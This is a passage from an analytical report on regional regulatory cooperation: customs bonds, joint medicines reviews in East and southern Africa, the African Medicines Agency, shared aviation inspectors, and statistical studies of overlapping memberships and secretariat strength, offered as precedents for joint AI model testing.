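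In Mercosur, the South American customs union, importers could pay the common tariff twice on goods from outside the bloc, once on entry and again when the goods crossed an internal border. In 2009 Paraguay vetoed a compromise to end the double charge because, as a landlocked country, it feared losing customs revenue (MercoPress, 2009). Ministers approved a common customs code in August 2010, and Argentina put it into national law in December 2012, according to Marval's *Mercosur Customs Code* (2012). The EAC had avoided Paraguay's objection by letting each state collect its own duties.

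### A record at every crossing

When Kenya exports goods to the Democratic Republic of Congo through Tanzania and Burundi, each state on the route confirms the truck's arrival to the one before it. Burundi then tells Kenya that the goods have left the region, and Kenya releases the bond. If a confirmation is missing, Kenya can see where on the route it is missing and which authority to ask. The exporter and the insurer also have reason to ask, because the bond stays open. When a state quietly ignores a product standard, there is no such record until an exporter complains.

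The Observatory's figures also show the stage at which goods wait. Kenyan customs took an average of 27 hours to release cargo at Mombasa in the first five months of 2026, but 120 hours in June. The wait for collection after release fell from between 70 and 93 hours in the earlier months to 34 hours in June. The delay had moved from the cargo owners to the customs process, though the figures do not show why.

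Publishing such figures can put pressure on a government. The Star (2026) reported that an evaluation in December 2025 found 22 to 27 police roadblocks between Mombasa and the Ugandan border, where the regional target is fewer than five. Trucks were taking 76 to 80 hours instead of 36 to 48. In April 2026 Kenya promised to remove roadblocks and meet the time target, according to New Vision's *Kenya moves to cut transit time* (2026). Trips averaged 75 hours in the first half of the year, but most of that period came before the promise could have any effect.

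Some evidence suggests that visible problems get solved. ODI, a British research institute, found that customs and trade procedures accounted for more than 45 percent of the barriers that East African states had resolved since monitoring began in 2009. This evidence would be stronger if we knew what share of the complaints concerned customs.

Customs records can also mislead. They show how quickly officers released a container but not how well they inspected it, so a state could meet every time target by releasing trucks without proper checks. The records also depend on what traders declare. Cargo declared for South Sudan at Mombasa fell by 43 percent in the first half of 2026, partly because some owners began declaring their cargo for a neighbouring country after a tax change, then changed the destination once the truck was on the road.

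## Evaluations of joint medicines reviews and aviation safety inspection

Judging whether a medicine is safe takes pharmacists and other scientists, and some states have very few of them. *Regulatory performance of the East African Community joint assessment procedure* (Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues, 2023) reports that around 2021 Burundi's medicines agency had three people to review applications and Tanzania's had 55. Joint review lets such agencies share their experts, and regional aviation bodies do the same with safety inspectors. Both are closer precedents for proposals to test AI models jointly than roaming or customs are, because the scarce resource is expert judgement.

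### How a joint review works

A company that wants to sell a medicine usually has to register it with each country's agency by submitting a dossier of evidence on its quality, safety and effectiveness. In East Africa, approval took 24 months on average before joint reviews began, according to *Coming together to improve access to medicines* (Sillo, Ambali and colleagues, 2020). It took this long even though most states accepted shorter dossiers for medicines that a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration had already approved.

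The EAC launched its Medicines Regulatory Harmonization programme in 2012 and began joint reviews in 2015. Seven agencies take part, including separate ones for mainland Tanzania and Zanzibar.

1. The company sends one dossier to the Tanzanian agency, which leads for the region and checks by day 10 that the dossier is complete.
2. Uganda's agency leads an inspection of the factory if one is needed, which can add 180 days.
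3. Reviewers from two agencies finish a first assessment by day 65.
4. By day 90, reviewers from all seven agencies discuss the findings and agree on questions for the company. There can be up to three rounds of questions.
5. The EAC secretariat sends the company a joint recommendation by day 300.
6. The company applies, and pays a fee, in each country where it wants to sell the medicine. Each agency then makes its own decision, with a target of 90 working days.

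The timetable works only if companies answer quickly, since each round of questions can last about 180 days. Reviewers can use a shorter procedure for medicines that the World Health Organization (WHO) or a regulator it recognizes has already approved, relying on the earlier assessment and concentrating on the balance of benefit and risk.

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started a similar scheme in 2013, called ZaZiBoNa after the first two letters of each country's name. SADC's health ministers endorsed it a year later. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes a different order of steps, in which the company first submits the same dossier, with the usual fees, to at least two participating countries and then asks for a joint review. A coordinator from Zimbabwe's agency assigns one country to write the assessment and another to check it,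 and the WHO checks the quality of both reports. Reviewers from the active members discuss the case at a quarterly session and send a recommendation to the countries, which make the final decisions.

A country can be an active member only if it has a law on registering medicines and its own staff to assess them. Nine SADC states now qualify, and the others either take part without reviewing dossiers or only observe.

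Neither scheme can register a medicine itself. Sithole and colleagues regard this as an advantage at the start, because countries joined quickly when they stood to lose neither fees nor control. Kenya's and Uganda's agencies get all their income from fees, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* (Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues, 2024), so a regional approval that replaced national applications would threaten that income.

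### How many medicines, and how fast

Over roughly ten years, the East African programme reviewed about 202 products and recommended 107, or 53 percent. ZaZiBoNa had considered 289 products by October 2019 and completed reviews of 203. It recommended 56 percent of those 203 for registration and rejected 20 percent, and companies withdrew the other 24 percent. Nearly all were generics, cheaper copies of existing medicines. The rejections are evidence that reviewers did more than approve what they received, although no evaluation checked whether the approved medicines turned out to be sound.

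The joint procedure received far fewer applications than East African agencies received directly. Between 2015 and 2017, the agencies received more than 3,500 direct applications in the new common format, according to *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* (Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues, 2020). The joint procedure received 49 in the same period, or about one for every 70 direct applications.

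ZaZiBoNa aims to reach a recommendation within a median of nine months. The median was five months in 2014, nine in each of the next three years, 18 in 2018 and nine again in 2019. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* reports that it was 12 months by December 2021. Review times in East Africa varied even more.

| Year of recommendation | All products (median days) | Full review | Shorter review |
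|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 933 | 568 | 975 |
| 2019 | 311 | 823 | 311 |
| 2020 | 274 | 244 | 294 |
| 2021 | 606 | 638 | 402 |

The target was 465 days. The table covers only 69 products in total, so a few slow cases can move a median by months. Of the 19 products that the agencies recommended in 2018, 11 had been waiting since the first half of 2016.

Mashingia and colleagues attribute most of the 2018 delays to companies that answered questions late. Their figures only partly support this. For applications with complete records, regulators spent a median of 327 days on scientific assessment in 2018, while companies took a median of 176 days to answer. In 2021 the medians were 316 and 90 days. The lead author runs the programme at the EAC secretariat, and the Gates Foundation funded both the programme and the study. These ties are a reason to give the day counts more weight than the explanations.

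### The wait after a joint recommendation

In 2015 the Swiss company Roche submitted two cancer medicines, bevacizumab and trastuzumab, for the first joint review. US regulators had approved them in 2004 and 1998, yet no EAC country had registered either. Tanzania registered both within four months of the joint application, and Kenya and Uganda followed. The system was meant to work this way, but this case was not typical.

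| Agency | Reviewers, around 2021 | Median days from joint recommendation to registration, 2018–2021 | Registered, of 15 early joint applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania (mainland) | 55 | 515 | 15 |
| Uganda | 30 | 582 | 7 |
| Rwanda | 15 | 649 | 9 |
| Kenya | 28 | 683 | 13 |
| Burundi | 3 | 965 | 1 |

The last column comes from Ndomondo-Sigonda, Miot and colleagues (2021), in *Harmonization of medical products regulation*. The target for the wait was 116 calendar days, and every agency with usable data took more than four times as long. Even in 2020, the best year for joint reviews, the median of 274 days plus Tanzania's 515 comes to 789, which is longer than the 24 months that approval took before the programme existed. (Medians of separate stages don't add up exactly, so this is only a rough guide.)

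Part of the delay was the companies' choice. They have two years to apply nationally after a recommendation, and the figures include the time they take. They also skip small markets. By 2019 only one product had won registration from five of the agencies, and none had won it from more.

The agencies also caused delays, some by sending the medicine through their own scientific committee again. A reviewer's judgement is of little use to an agency without the reasons for it. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Ngum, Mashingia and colleagues, 2022) quotes an agency that received only the list of recommended products, without the assessment report it needed for its own decision.

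The size of the problem is uncertain. In 2020 Mashingia and colleagues reported waits of 60 to 90 days in Tanzania and 120 to 180 days in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. Either registration slowed a great deal afterwards or the two studies measured different things. But in the survey for *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*, all the applicants who had used the East African procedure reported late national approvals, some more than a year late, and many had concluded that the ordinary national route was faster.

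In principle, ZaZiBoNa avoids some of this, because its members already have the dossier and the fee when the recommendation arrives. But some countries sent the joint questions to companies late or not at all, so a company could hear about the same product from different countries at different times.

None of the African schemes legally obliges a state to follow a joint recommendation. East African health ministers made a non-binding agreement in 2018 to base decisions on joint work. The exceptions are one-way arrangements. Zanzibar automatically accepts Tanzania's registrations, and Eswatini, Mauritius and Namibia accept South Africa's (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, 2024, *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*). Small agencies seem to accept a large neighbour's decisions more easily than large agencies accept each other's.

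### What evaluators can learn without a comparison group

The programme's best-known result is that approval times in East Africa fell from 24 months to 8–14. *Assessment of Regulatory Submissions in East Africa and West Africa* (Ossei-Agyeman-Yeboah, Mashingia and Mukanga) and the summary of the 2020 article by Mashingia and colleagues both credit the joint procedure with this. But the body of the 2020 article gives the figures for *national* assessments, which each agency carried out alone. Kenya's times fell from about 24 months to 8–14, Tanzania's from 24 to 10–12, and Uganda's from 18 to 14–16.

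If the body of the article is right, the best-known gain came largely on applications that never went through a joint review. The regional programme may still deserve some credit, since it introduced the common dossier format and trained staff, but the gain would then reflect harmonized paperwork more than pooled judgement. It would also explain why companies preferred the national route, since a joint review took a median of 372 days, not counting the national stage.

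The baseline is also weak, because evaluators estimated it afterwards with help from past applicants. Agencies were getting new computer systems and more staff during the same years, and no one knows how much times would have fallen without the regional programme.

An evaluation of this kind can still show that the procedure ran, how many products went through it and how long they waited at each stage. The stage times are the most useful part because they show that the worst delay was in the national agencies, where a faster joint session would not help. An evaluator could test whether joint review saves time by comparing it with the same agencies' national reviews of similar medicines in the same years. The medicines would have to be similar because the joint procedure attracted a high share of cancer and heart medicines.

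Surveys of the regulators are weak evidence. All seven East African agencies named shorter approval times as a main benefit, but the people answering had taken part in the reviews. In the 2024 comparison, most agencies in southern and West Africa did not report shorter times, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim by Sithole and colleagues that ZaZiBoNa was faster than most of its members. Regulators in all three regions thought patients got good medicines sooner, but not more cheaply.

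The joint reviews were also stricter than some national ones. For example, some agencies had waived proof that a generic acts in the body like the original medicine, but the joint reviewers required it. This is only weak evidence against Maggi and Ossa's prediction of looser common rules, because the joint reviews did not replace the national ones. A company with a weak dossier could still apply directly to a less strict agency, and regulators told Ngum and colleagues that some may do so.

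### Whether weaker agencies gained skill

The WHO rates medicines agencies on four maturity levels. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* describes a level 1 agency as having no formal approach to regulation, and a level 2 agency as reacting to problems with only parts of a system in place. A level 3 agency has a stable system that performs most core functions well, and a level 4 agency also improves continuously in line with the best international practice. Assessors use more than 268 indicators in nine areas, such as registration, inspection and laboratory testing.

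*Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa* reports that nine African agencies had reached level 3 by October 2025 and nearly 84 percent were below it. The levels measure whether an agency has a working system, not how quickly it works. Tanzania was the first in Africa to reach level 3, but its median wait after a joint recommendation was still 515 days.

When the East African programme began, Burundi, Rwanda and Zanzibar regulated medicines only through departments or boards inside their health ministries. The programme paired each with a stronger agency: Burundi with Tanzania, Rwanda with Uganda and Zanzibar with Kenya. Rwanda has since set up its own agency, which reached level 3 in December 2024. *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* lists only Rwanda and Tanzania at that level, so Rwanda had apparently overtaken Uganda.

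Burundi had the same programme but much worse results. It started registering medicines and approved 216 of its first 630 applications, but all four pharmacists it trained for joint reviews left for other jobs. South Sudan, which joined later, was still not reviewing applications in 2022. One difference between Rwanda and Burundi is money, and training helps an agency only if it can afford to keep the people it trains. Rwanda's agency gets 76 percent of its income from fees and had a budget of about $9.2 million in 2023. Burundi's agency gets a fixed sum from the government, and the fees it collects go to the national bank.

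The division of labour may also have limited what the weaker agencies learned. The well-staffed agencies took the new and complex dossiers, while the others handled companies' replies to questions. This was a sensible way to get reviews done, but it gave less practice to the weaker agencies, which needed it more.

There is little sign that the weaker agencies came to depend on the stronger ones. Mashingia and colleagues found in 2020 that even the less experienced agencies often preferred to build up their own expertise. That may be the wrong choice for a very small agency. Zanzibar, for example, does not repeat the review of medicines that Tanzania has registered, which frees its 12 reviewers for other work.

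### When donor money fell

The Gates Foundation, the British aid ministry and the US Treasury gave almost $25 million between 2012 and 2017. About $9 million directly supported the EAC's activities, and $10 million went to organizations that assisted it, such as the WHO and the World Bank. Member states were supposed to pay a growing share after a few years, but little of their money arrived. Over roughly the next two years, the secretariat received only $500,000 more from Gates, and $750,000 from the US aid agency for monitoring the safety of medicines already on sale.

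The joint reviews continued after the donors' money ended, and their pace increased. The programme had assessed 83 applications by August 2019 and 159 by November 2021. The agencies of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda hosted meetings and paid their own staff's costs for joint factory inspections, and the heads of the agencies agreed to cover most other meeting costs, apart from flights. The end of donor funding also removed some paperwork. Funds had passed from the World Bank to the secretariat and then to the agencies, and late payments had sometimes forced the agencies to postpone joint work.

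Fees could replace donors only if the joint work is now much cheaper to run. The $9 million is roughly $1.8 million a year, and the programme has handled about 20 applications a year, so each would have to bring in $90,000. Much of the money went on start-up work such as writing guidelines and training. But even if running costs were a tenth as high, the fee would be $9,000, more than the $7,250 that a foreign maker of generics pays to apply to all five East African agencies that charge. West Africa's scheme already charges a regional fee, and in 2024 the other two schemes were planning to try one.

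ZaZiBoNa was more frugal from the start. The country that hosts a quarterly session pays for it, and manufacturers pay for factory inspections. Donors, including the Gates Foundation and the World Bank, have paid for training and other support. Sithole and colleagues expected the scheme to survive without donors, which is plausible, although donors were still contributing at the time.

The national agencies depend little on donors. Donations provided 2 percent of income in Rwanda, 0.6 percent in Tanzania, 8.8 percent in Zanzibar, and nothing in Kenya or Uganda. But governments left foreign donors to fund the shared work, as one would expect when each state hopes another will pay for a common benefit.

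### The African Medicines Agency in 2026

The African Union has now added a continental body, the African Medicines Agency. The Union's assembly adopted the treaty in February 2019, and it took effect in November 2021 after 15 countries ratified it. Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, became the 34th of 55 member states to ratify, as Obinna (2026) reports in *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*.

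The African Medicines Agency has operated from Kigali since late 2025. In October 2026 it set up seven technical committees, according to allAfrica's *L'AMA ouvre deux pôles pour «renforcer les capacités de production locales»* (2026). Under the treaty, such committees review dossiers, inspect factories and write scientific opinions. A day later the agency opened two hubs, one to identify skills gaps and coordinate training and the other to help local manufacturers bring products to market, as allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026) describes. The agency is still being built, so it is too early to judge it by the medicines that reach patients.

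The African Medicines Agency's opinions do not bind states, whereas an approval through the EU's central procedure is valid in every member state. Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026), in *The African Medicines Agency*, argue that respect for national sovereignty was critical to getting the treaty ratified. They are probably right, though Darko heads the agency. But non-binding opinions leave national registration, the slowest stage of the East African procedure, unchanged. A company could wait for a continental opinion and then wait again in each country.

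The same doubt applies to the agency's funding. A conference of ministers from the ratifying states sets those states' contributions, and East African states had also promised to pay a growing share of their own programme.

### Shared aviation inspectors

Every state must check the airlines, aircraft and crews that it licenses, but a small state may not be able to employ an expert for each task. A regional safety oversight organization lets such states share inspectors. The *Safety Oversight Manual* of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, recommends these organizations to states that lack the resources for effective oversight on their own. Some regional schemes are temporary projects that train and advise national staff under a memorandum. Others are permanent bodies with their own legal personality, and may carry out inspections on a state's behalf. A state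 that relies on a temporary project and hires no inspectors of its own will be short of inspectors again when the project ends.

ICAO audits the states themselves to assess whether each has put its oversight system into practice effectively and consistently, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. The system has eight critical elements, including legislation, qualified staff, licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety concerns. A state's score, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable audit questions it answers satisfactorily. *Safety Oversight* notes that ICAO wanted every state to reach at least 60 percent by 2017. Like the WHO's maturity levels, the score measures how well a state can oversee safety, not how many accidents it has.

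The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is the clearest example of a regional organization that others trust. Under an arrangement signed in 2014, ICAO accepts EASA's checks of member states in certain areas in place of its own audits, according to Sassofia (2026), a training company. East African medicines agencies have not accepted joint reviews in place of their own to this extent, even when their own staff took part. However, EASA is backed by binding EU law and has many rich members, so its record is a poor guide to what a group of small, poor states could do.

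The record is less encouraging for those states. ICAO's manual notes that after many safety projects over several decades, a number of states still had major difficulty overseeing aviation. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Report* for 2022 to 2024 also describes difficulties that states continue to face. This does not prove that sharing inspectors fails, since the states that most need to share probably had the weakest oversight to begin with.

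The public scores alone cannot show whether a regional organization improved its members' results. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone compare states' latest scores with the global average, but a member with a low score today may have joined with a much lower one. An evaluator would need earlier audit results for members and for similar states that did not join. Separate scores for the eight elements would also help, because shared inspectors should improve surveillance and licensing, but each parliament still has to pass its own aviation law. If a member's score for legislation rose as much as its other scores, a national reform would be a more likely cause than the regional organization.

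## Cross-country statistics on overlapping memberships and secretariats

The earlier cases suggest that weak secretariats hold regional work back, but the evidence on overlapping membership is mixed. COMESA's customs bond helped the East African states that also belonged to COMESA, but a second membership can also bring a conflicting tariff. A handful of cases cannot show whether overlap more often helps or hurts, so researchers have examined data on dozens of organizations.

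Their statistics measure trade, whether an organization survives, or how much power it has. These are only proxies for success in technical regulation, because none of them records whether states apply a common technical rule. ASEAN could harmonize its rules for cosmetics without much effect on its total trade, and an organization can last for decades while its members ignore its standards.

### How many African bodies there are

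*Agenda 2063 and the role of Africa's overlapping regional organisations* (Söderbaum and Stapel, 2022) counts about 50 African regional organizations at the end of the 1970s and 156 in 2020. The 156 include 19 with broad mandates, like the African Union, and 80 independent bodies with a single task, like the Inter-African Coffee Organisation. The other 57 are agencies of these bodies, so the total overstates the rivalry between organizations. *How Organizational Overlap Shapes Delegation* (Lenz, Eran and colleagues) counts only economic organizations and finds nine in 1970 and 19 in 2020.

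Most African states belong to several of these bodies. *Measuring multi-membership in economic integration and its trade-impact* (Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk, 2014) cites a United Nations count from 2004, when 47 of Africa's 53 states at the time were in more than one regional trade agreement.

Many of these overlaps are harmless. Söderbaum and Stapel call an overlap competitive only if two bodies share both members and a mandate. In West Africa, for example, three regional bodies have members in common but do different work. One regulates electricity, another links the national grids and a third promotes renewable energy. Competitive overlap is most common in health, in environment and climate, and in political and economic integration.

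### How a second membership can hurt or help

The most direct problem with overlapping memberships is conflicting rules. A rule of origin determines whether a product counts as made within a trade bloc and so qualifies for its lower tariffs. SADC and COMESA had completely different rules of origin, according to research that Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk cite. A product from Malawi, which belongs to both, could therefore qualify under one set and fail under the other. Technical rules can also clash. Kenya could not adopt an East African standard word for word, as the EAC requires, if COMESA required a different standard for the same product. AI rules may also conflict, since African states already have overlapping AI frameworks.

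A second membership also brings a second set of fees, meetings, procedures and deadlines. This is hardest on small agencies such as Burundi's medicines regulator, whose few reviewers would have had to work on a second regional review scheme as well as the first.

A state with two bodies to choose from can also take a matter to whichever requires less of it, which political scientists call forum shopping. *Mapping African regional cooperation*, by the European think tank ECFR, lists this among the drawbacks of overlap between African bodies that work on peace and security. Forum shopping also weakens enforcement, because a threat to suspend a state's privileges in one bloc deters it less if it has similar privileges in another.

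Overlap can help when a smaller group moves first inside a larger one. ECOWAS initially removed tariffs only on unprocessed goods and traditional handicrafts. The Mano River Union, which includes Liberia and Sierra Leone, also covered industrial goods, so Liberia could open its market further to a few neighbours without waiting for all of ECOWAS. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg similarly kept their own union inside the European Economic Community. This works best if the two sets of rules are compatible. For example, ECOWAS agreed on common rules of origin and customs declaration forms with the monetary union to which about half its members belonged.

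### Why the trade estimates disagree

Studies of the effect of overlap on trade have reached opposite conclusions.

Chacha's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Regional Integration Arrangements in the Developing World* (2011), found that overlapping memberships had a negative effect on trade. Chacha's *Regional integration and the challenge of overlapping memberships on trade* (2014) reached the same conclusion using measures for both blocs and individual countries. By contrast, Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk found a positive effect in ECOWAS and no significant effect in SADC. *Supplementary Trade Benefits of Multi-Memberships in African Regional Trade Agreements* (2019) found trade gains across Africa that grew with the number of memberships.

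| Study | Sample | Measure of overlap | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chacha (thesis) | 22 blocs in the developing world, up to 2007 | Share of a bloc's members that also belong to other blocs | Share of the members' trade that stays within the bloc | Negative |
| Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk | 25 countries in ECOWAS and SADC, 1980–2006 | Number of bodies that two countries share | Exports from one to the other | Positive in ECOWAS, insignificant in SADC |
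| *Supplementary Trade Benefits of Multi-Memberships in African Regional Trade Agreements* | 53 African countries, 1995–2014 | Number of blocs that two countries share, and number of memberships within each bloc | Trade between African countries | Positive |

The thesis estimates that a bloc whose members all belong to other blocs loses only about a quarter of a percentage point of its internal trade share in the first year, compared with a bloc where none do. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak threshold. The equation also carries about 97 percent of each year's trade share forward to the next, so a permanent move from no overlap to full overlap would eventually lower that share by about nine points. This long-run figure is fragile, because carrying forward 98.5 percent instead would raise the loss to 17 points.

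Chacha illustrates the effect with COMESA, where the share of members in other blocs rose from 75 to 80 percent between 2005 and 2006 and the internal trade share fell from 9.26 to 6.88 percent. Under the thesis's equation, such a small increase in overlap would lower the trade share by only about 0.01 points in the first year, so nearly all of the fall must have had another cause. A second example, a fall in ASEAN's internal trade share in 1998, coincides with the Asian financial crisis.

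The positive estimates have problems too. Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk compare each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes permanent influences such as distance and language. Their estimate is 1.21 for ECOWAS, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.46, and 0.54 for SADC, with a standard error of 0.34. They conclude that overlap helps in ECOWAS because its smaller groups support the larger one, whereas SADC's members belong to rival bodies. But the SADC estimate is also positive, and the two estimates differ by 0.67. If they are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.57, so it could easily be due to chance.

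The size of the effect is even less certain. The paper interprets its overall estimate of 1.27 as a 1.27 percent rise in trade for each additional body that two countries share. In this kind of model, the estimate would normally mean that trade multiplies by e^1.27, or about 3.6. An effect that large from one more membership is hard to believe, especially since the bodies listed include a committee on drought control in the Sahel. The paper also describes Cabo Verde as a member of the Mano River Union, apparently by mistake.

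The trade data combine South Africa, Botswana, Lesotho, Namibia and Swaziland (now Eswatini) into a single unit, so they omit trade among these five countries. All five belong to the Southern African Customs Union, the clearest example in SADC of a smaller group that has integrated further than the larger one. The comparison therefore leaves out the kind of overlap in southern Africa that was most likely to help.

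The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Around 2010, Tanzania belonged to SADC and the EAC, and Zambia to SADC and COMESA. Under the thesis's measure, both count as SADC members with outside memberships, while under the pair measure they share only SADC. Outside memberships could weaken a bloc even if shared ones help its members trade.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the study of 53 countries also counted memberships within each bloc and still found a gain. The outcome each study measures may matter more. Suppose a country sells $20 million of goods to its partners in one bloc and $80 million elsewhere. It then joins a second bloc and sells an extra $10 million to new partners there. Its sales to the first bloc stay the same, but their share of its exports falls from 20 percent to about 18 percent. A study of trade shares would record a loss, even though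 a study of trade between pairs of countries would record a gain.

It would therefore be a mistake to advise states for or against joining a second body based on either the negative estimate or the positive ones. For technical rules, it matters more whether the second body has its own text on the same product. If it uses the first body's text, membership adds little burden beyond the extra meetings.

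### Why overlap may weaken secretariats

Overlap could also affect regulation by changing how much power states give to each body. Lenz and colleagues studied 24 African economic organizations from 1970 to 2020. They measured the overlap between two organizations by multiplying the share of members by the share of policies that the two have in common. An organization that shares half its members and 40 percent of its policies with another has an overlap of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. They then averaged each organization's overlap with all the others.

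They found that organizations with more overlap had delegated less power to independent bodies such as secretariats and courts. Pairs of organizations that overlapped heavily also tended to differ more in how much power their members had given them. Neither shared members alone nor shared policies alone had a significant effect. This fits the distinction between competitive and harmless overlap.

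States that belong to several regional bodies might hold back from strengthening any one of them for two reasons. First, a secretariat is useful partly because it tells each state what the others want and whether they are keeping their promises. States that already meet in several bodies, as Kenya and Uganda do in the EAC, COMESA, the African Union and a body for the Horn of Africa, learn much of this directly. Second, states have less reason to strengthen one body if they can turn to another. The International Conference on the Great Lakes Region has suffered from this, since Tanzania and Zambia give priority to SADC, and Rwanda and Uganda to the EAC.

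The first reason is less convincing for technical rules. Officials who meet often may learn which governments want a common food standard, but they will not learn whether inspectors at a distant border post apply it unless someone collects that information.

Average overlap rose from about 0.05 in the early 1970s to 0.12 in 2020, and average delegation roughly doubled between 1995 and 2005. The negative relationship between the two comes from a comparison that removes trends common to all the organizations and permanent differences between them. The direction of cause is also uncertain. The study uses the previous year's overlap, which helps to establish which came first, but states may also set up a new body because they have already decided not to strengthen the old one.

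### Living organizations and "zombies"

Many organizations continue to meet after they have stopped achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) classified 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. About 52 percent were alive, meaning that they met at least once a year and their members traded with each other at least as much as their size, distance and other basic features would predict. Another 38 percent were "zombies", which remained active but whose members traded less than predicted. The remaining 10 percent were dead, meaning that the standard yearbook of international organizations listed them as inactive or left them out. These figures seem to be averages over the years, since an organization can move back and forth between categories.

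Gray argues that the difference depends on whether a secretariat can attract good staff and act without constant approval from governments. Staff quality is difficult to observe, so the study uses as a proxy the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees in the secretariat's host city. The supplement was zero in Brussels (EU) and Gaborone (SADC) and 25 percent in Jakarta (ASEAN). It rose from 10 percent in 1997 to 20 percent in 2007 in Lusaka (COMESA). SADC and COMESA recruit from many of the same countries, so a good official would probably prefer Gaborone.

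For autonomy, the study uses a scale from 0 to 5 that reflects what an organization's institutions do in practice:

| Score | What the institutions can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No institutions above the states | |
| 1 | Exist in name only | ASEAN, COMESA |
| 2 | Gather information and advise | ECOWAS |
| 3 | Amend proposals | Andean Community after 1993 |
| 4 | Veto proposals | EU |
| 5 | Take the main decisions | |

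A regional body's score for practice can be very different from its score for formal powers. Lenz and colleagues coded treaties and other official documents, and rated ECOWAS and the EAC above the African Union for delegated power. Yet ECOWAS scores only 2 for practice, and mobile operators ignored the EAC's roaming caps despite its formal powers.

Organizations with more autonomy and based in more attractive cities were more likely to be alive. When Gray tested both factors together, an unattractive city raised the risk of becoming a zombie, while low autonomy raised the risk of death. The number of competing organizations in the region had no significant effect. This result does not contradict Lenz and colleagues, because a count of organizations does not measure how many members or policies those organizations share.

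The measures are rough. Hardship pay reflects crime and poor services, which could reduce a host country's trade as well as put off officials. ASEAN also fits the theory poorly, since it counts as alive despite having a score of 1 and an unattractive host city.

The categories are an even rougher guide to technical regulation. SADC counts as "alive" even though its standards bodies are weak. Gray also notes that ECOWAS achieved little on trade but became effective at peacekeeping. A trade measure misses that success, and it would also miss a good joint medicines review.

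### Secretariat size and survival

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked the simpler question of whether an organization continues to exist. They chose 150 of the 534 international organizations in an existing database to represent different regions and subjects, adding a few prominent ones such as the EU. The data run from 1815 to 2014. By the end of that period, 89 organizations still existed, 36 had ceased to exist, 16 had been replaced by a successor and nine had merged into another organization.

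A secretariat was counted as large if it had more than 50 permanent staff, on the grounds that smaller ones mostly organize meetings and translate documents, while larger ones also help to make policy. Organizations with more members do not always have more staff. A plant and animal health organization founded by eight Latin American states had 300 staff, while an export control arrangement with 42 members had 13. The EU had the most, with 43,000.

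Their model estimates the risk that an organization of a given age will die:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β·S + other factors)

Here h₀(t) is the basic risk at age t, and S is 1 for a large secretariat and 0 for a small one. For the years since 1945, β is −2.22. Because exp(−2.22) is about 0.11, an organization with a large secretariat had roughly a ninth of the risk of death of a similar one with a small secretariat, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 59 percent.

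Secretariat size was the only consistently significant predictor of an organization's death. Wars between members, falling national income and how democratic the members were had no significant effect. Treaty clauses that let states withdraw or amend the rules did not help either, although negotiators include them so that agreements can survive unexpected events. Replacement by a successor, by contrast, was more likely if members' preferences diverged or the organization had weak institutions.

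Only four organizations with large secretariats died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council and an intergovernmental bureau for computing. The true number may be higher because some records are missing. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had died. Debre and Dijkstra coded a secretariat as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so an organization that died long ago and left few records could count as small whatever its real size.

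The paper also used staff numbers from the last year available, when a failing organization might already have lost people. A check of older yearbooks found that few organizations had moved between the two categories, so this second problem is probably minor.

An organization's survival may not benefit the public. A large staff can broker compromises and find new uses for the organization, but it can also fight to keep its jobs and pensions. Debre and Dijkstra accept that survival is weak evidence of effectiveness. For technical regulation, a small committee that finishes a useful standard and disbands would do more good than a large secretariat that survives without influencing inspectors.

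### Whether strong secretariats cause success

States may give money and power to the secretariats of organizations they already value. A large secretariat would then reflect government support, and hiring more staff would not help an organization its members did not care about. Debre and Dijkstra do not settle whether this is the case.

States that disagree might deliberately design a weak organization. Gray tries to account for this in several ways, including controlling for how similarly members vote at the United Nations. This control helps only if UN votes reflect disagreement on the subject at hand. Two governments can vote together on most resolutions and still disagree about whether to accept each other's meat inspections.

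Another option is to measure autonomy in practice instead of on paper, so that the result does not just reflect what the founders intended. But this makes it more likely that the autonomy being measured is a consequence of success, because governments are probably more willing to let a secretariat use its powers when they like the results.

The evidence from cities is better. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to acknowledge the role of Guyana's prime minister in founding it. Guyana was fairly prosperous by regional standards then, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, and Georgetown became dangerous. A 2012 review found that the organization had trouble filling senior posts and that young professionals stayed only long enough to improve their CVs. The other members did not cause Guyana's decline by losing interest in the organization,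 so reverse causation is less likely here. However, this is one case, and most secretariat cities have not changed so much.

Cases where a secretariat's funding changed for outside reasons would help test whether its budget matters. East Africa's joint medicines reviews continued after donors cut the secretariat's funding, which suggests that the national agencies' interest in the work mattered more than the secretariat's budget, at least once donors had paid for the start-up work.

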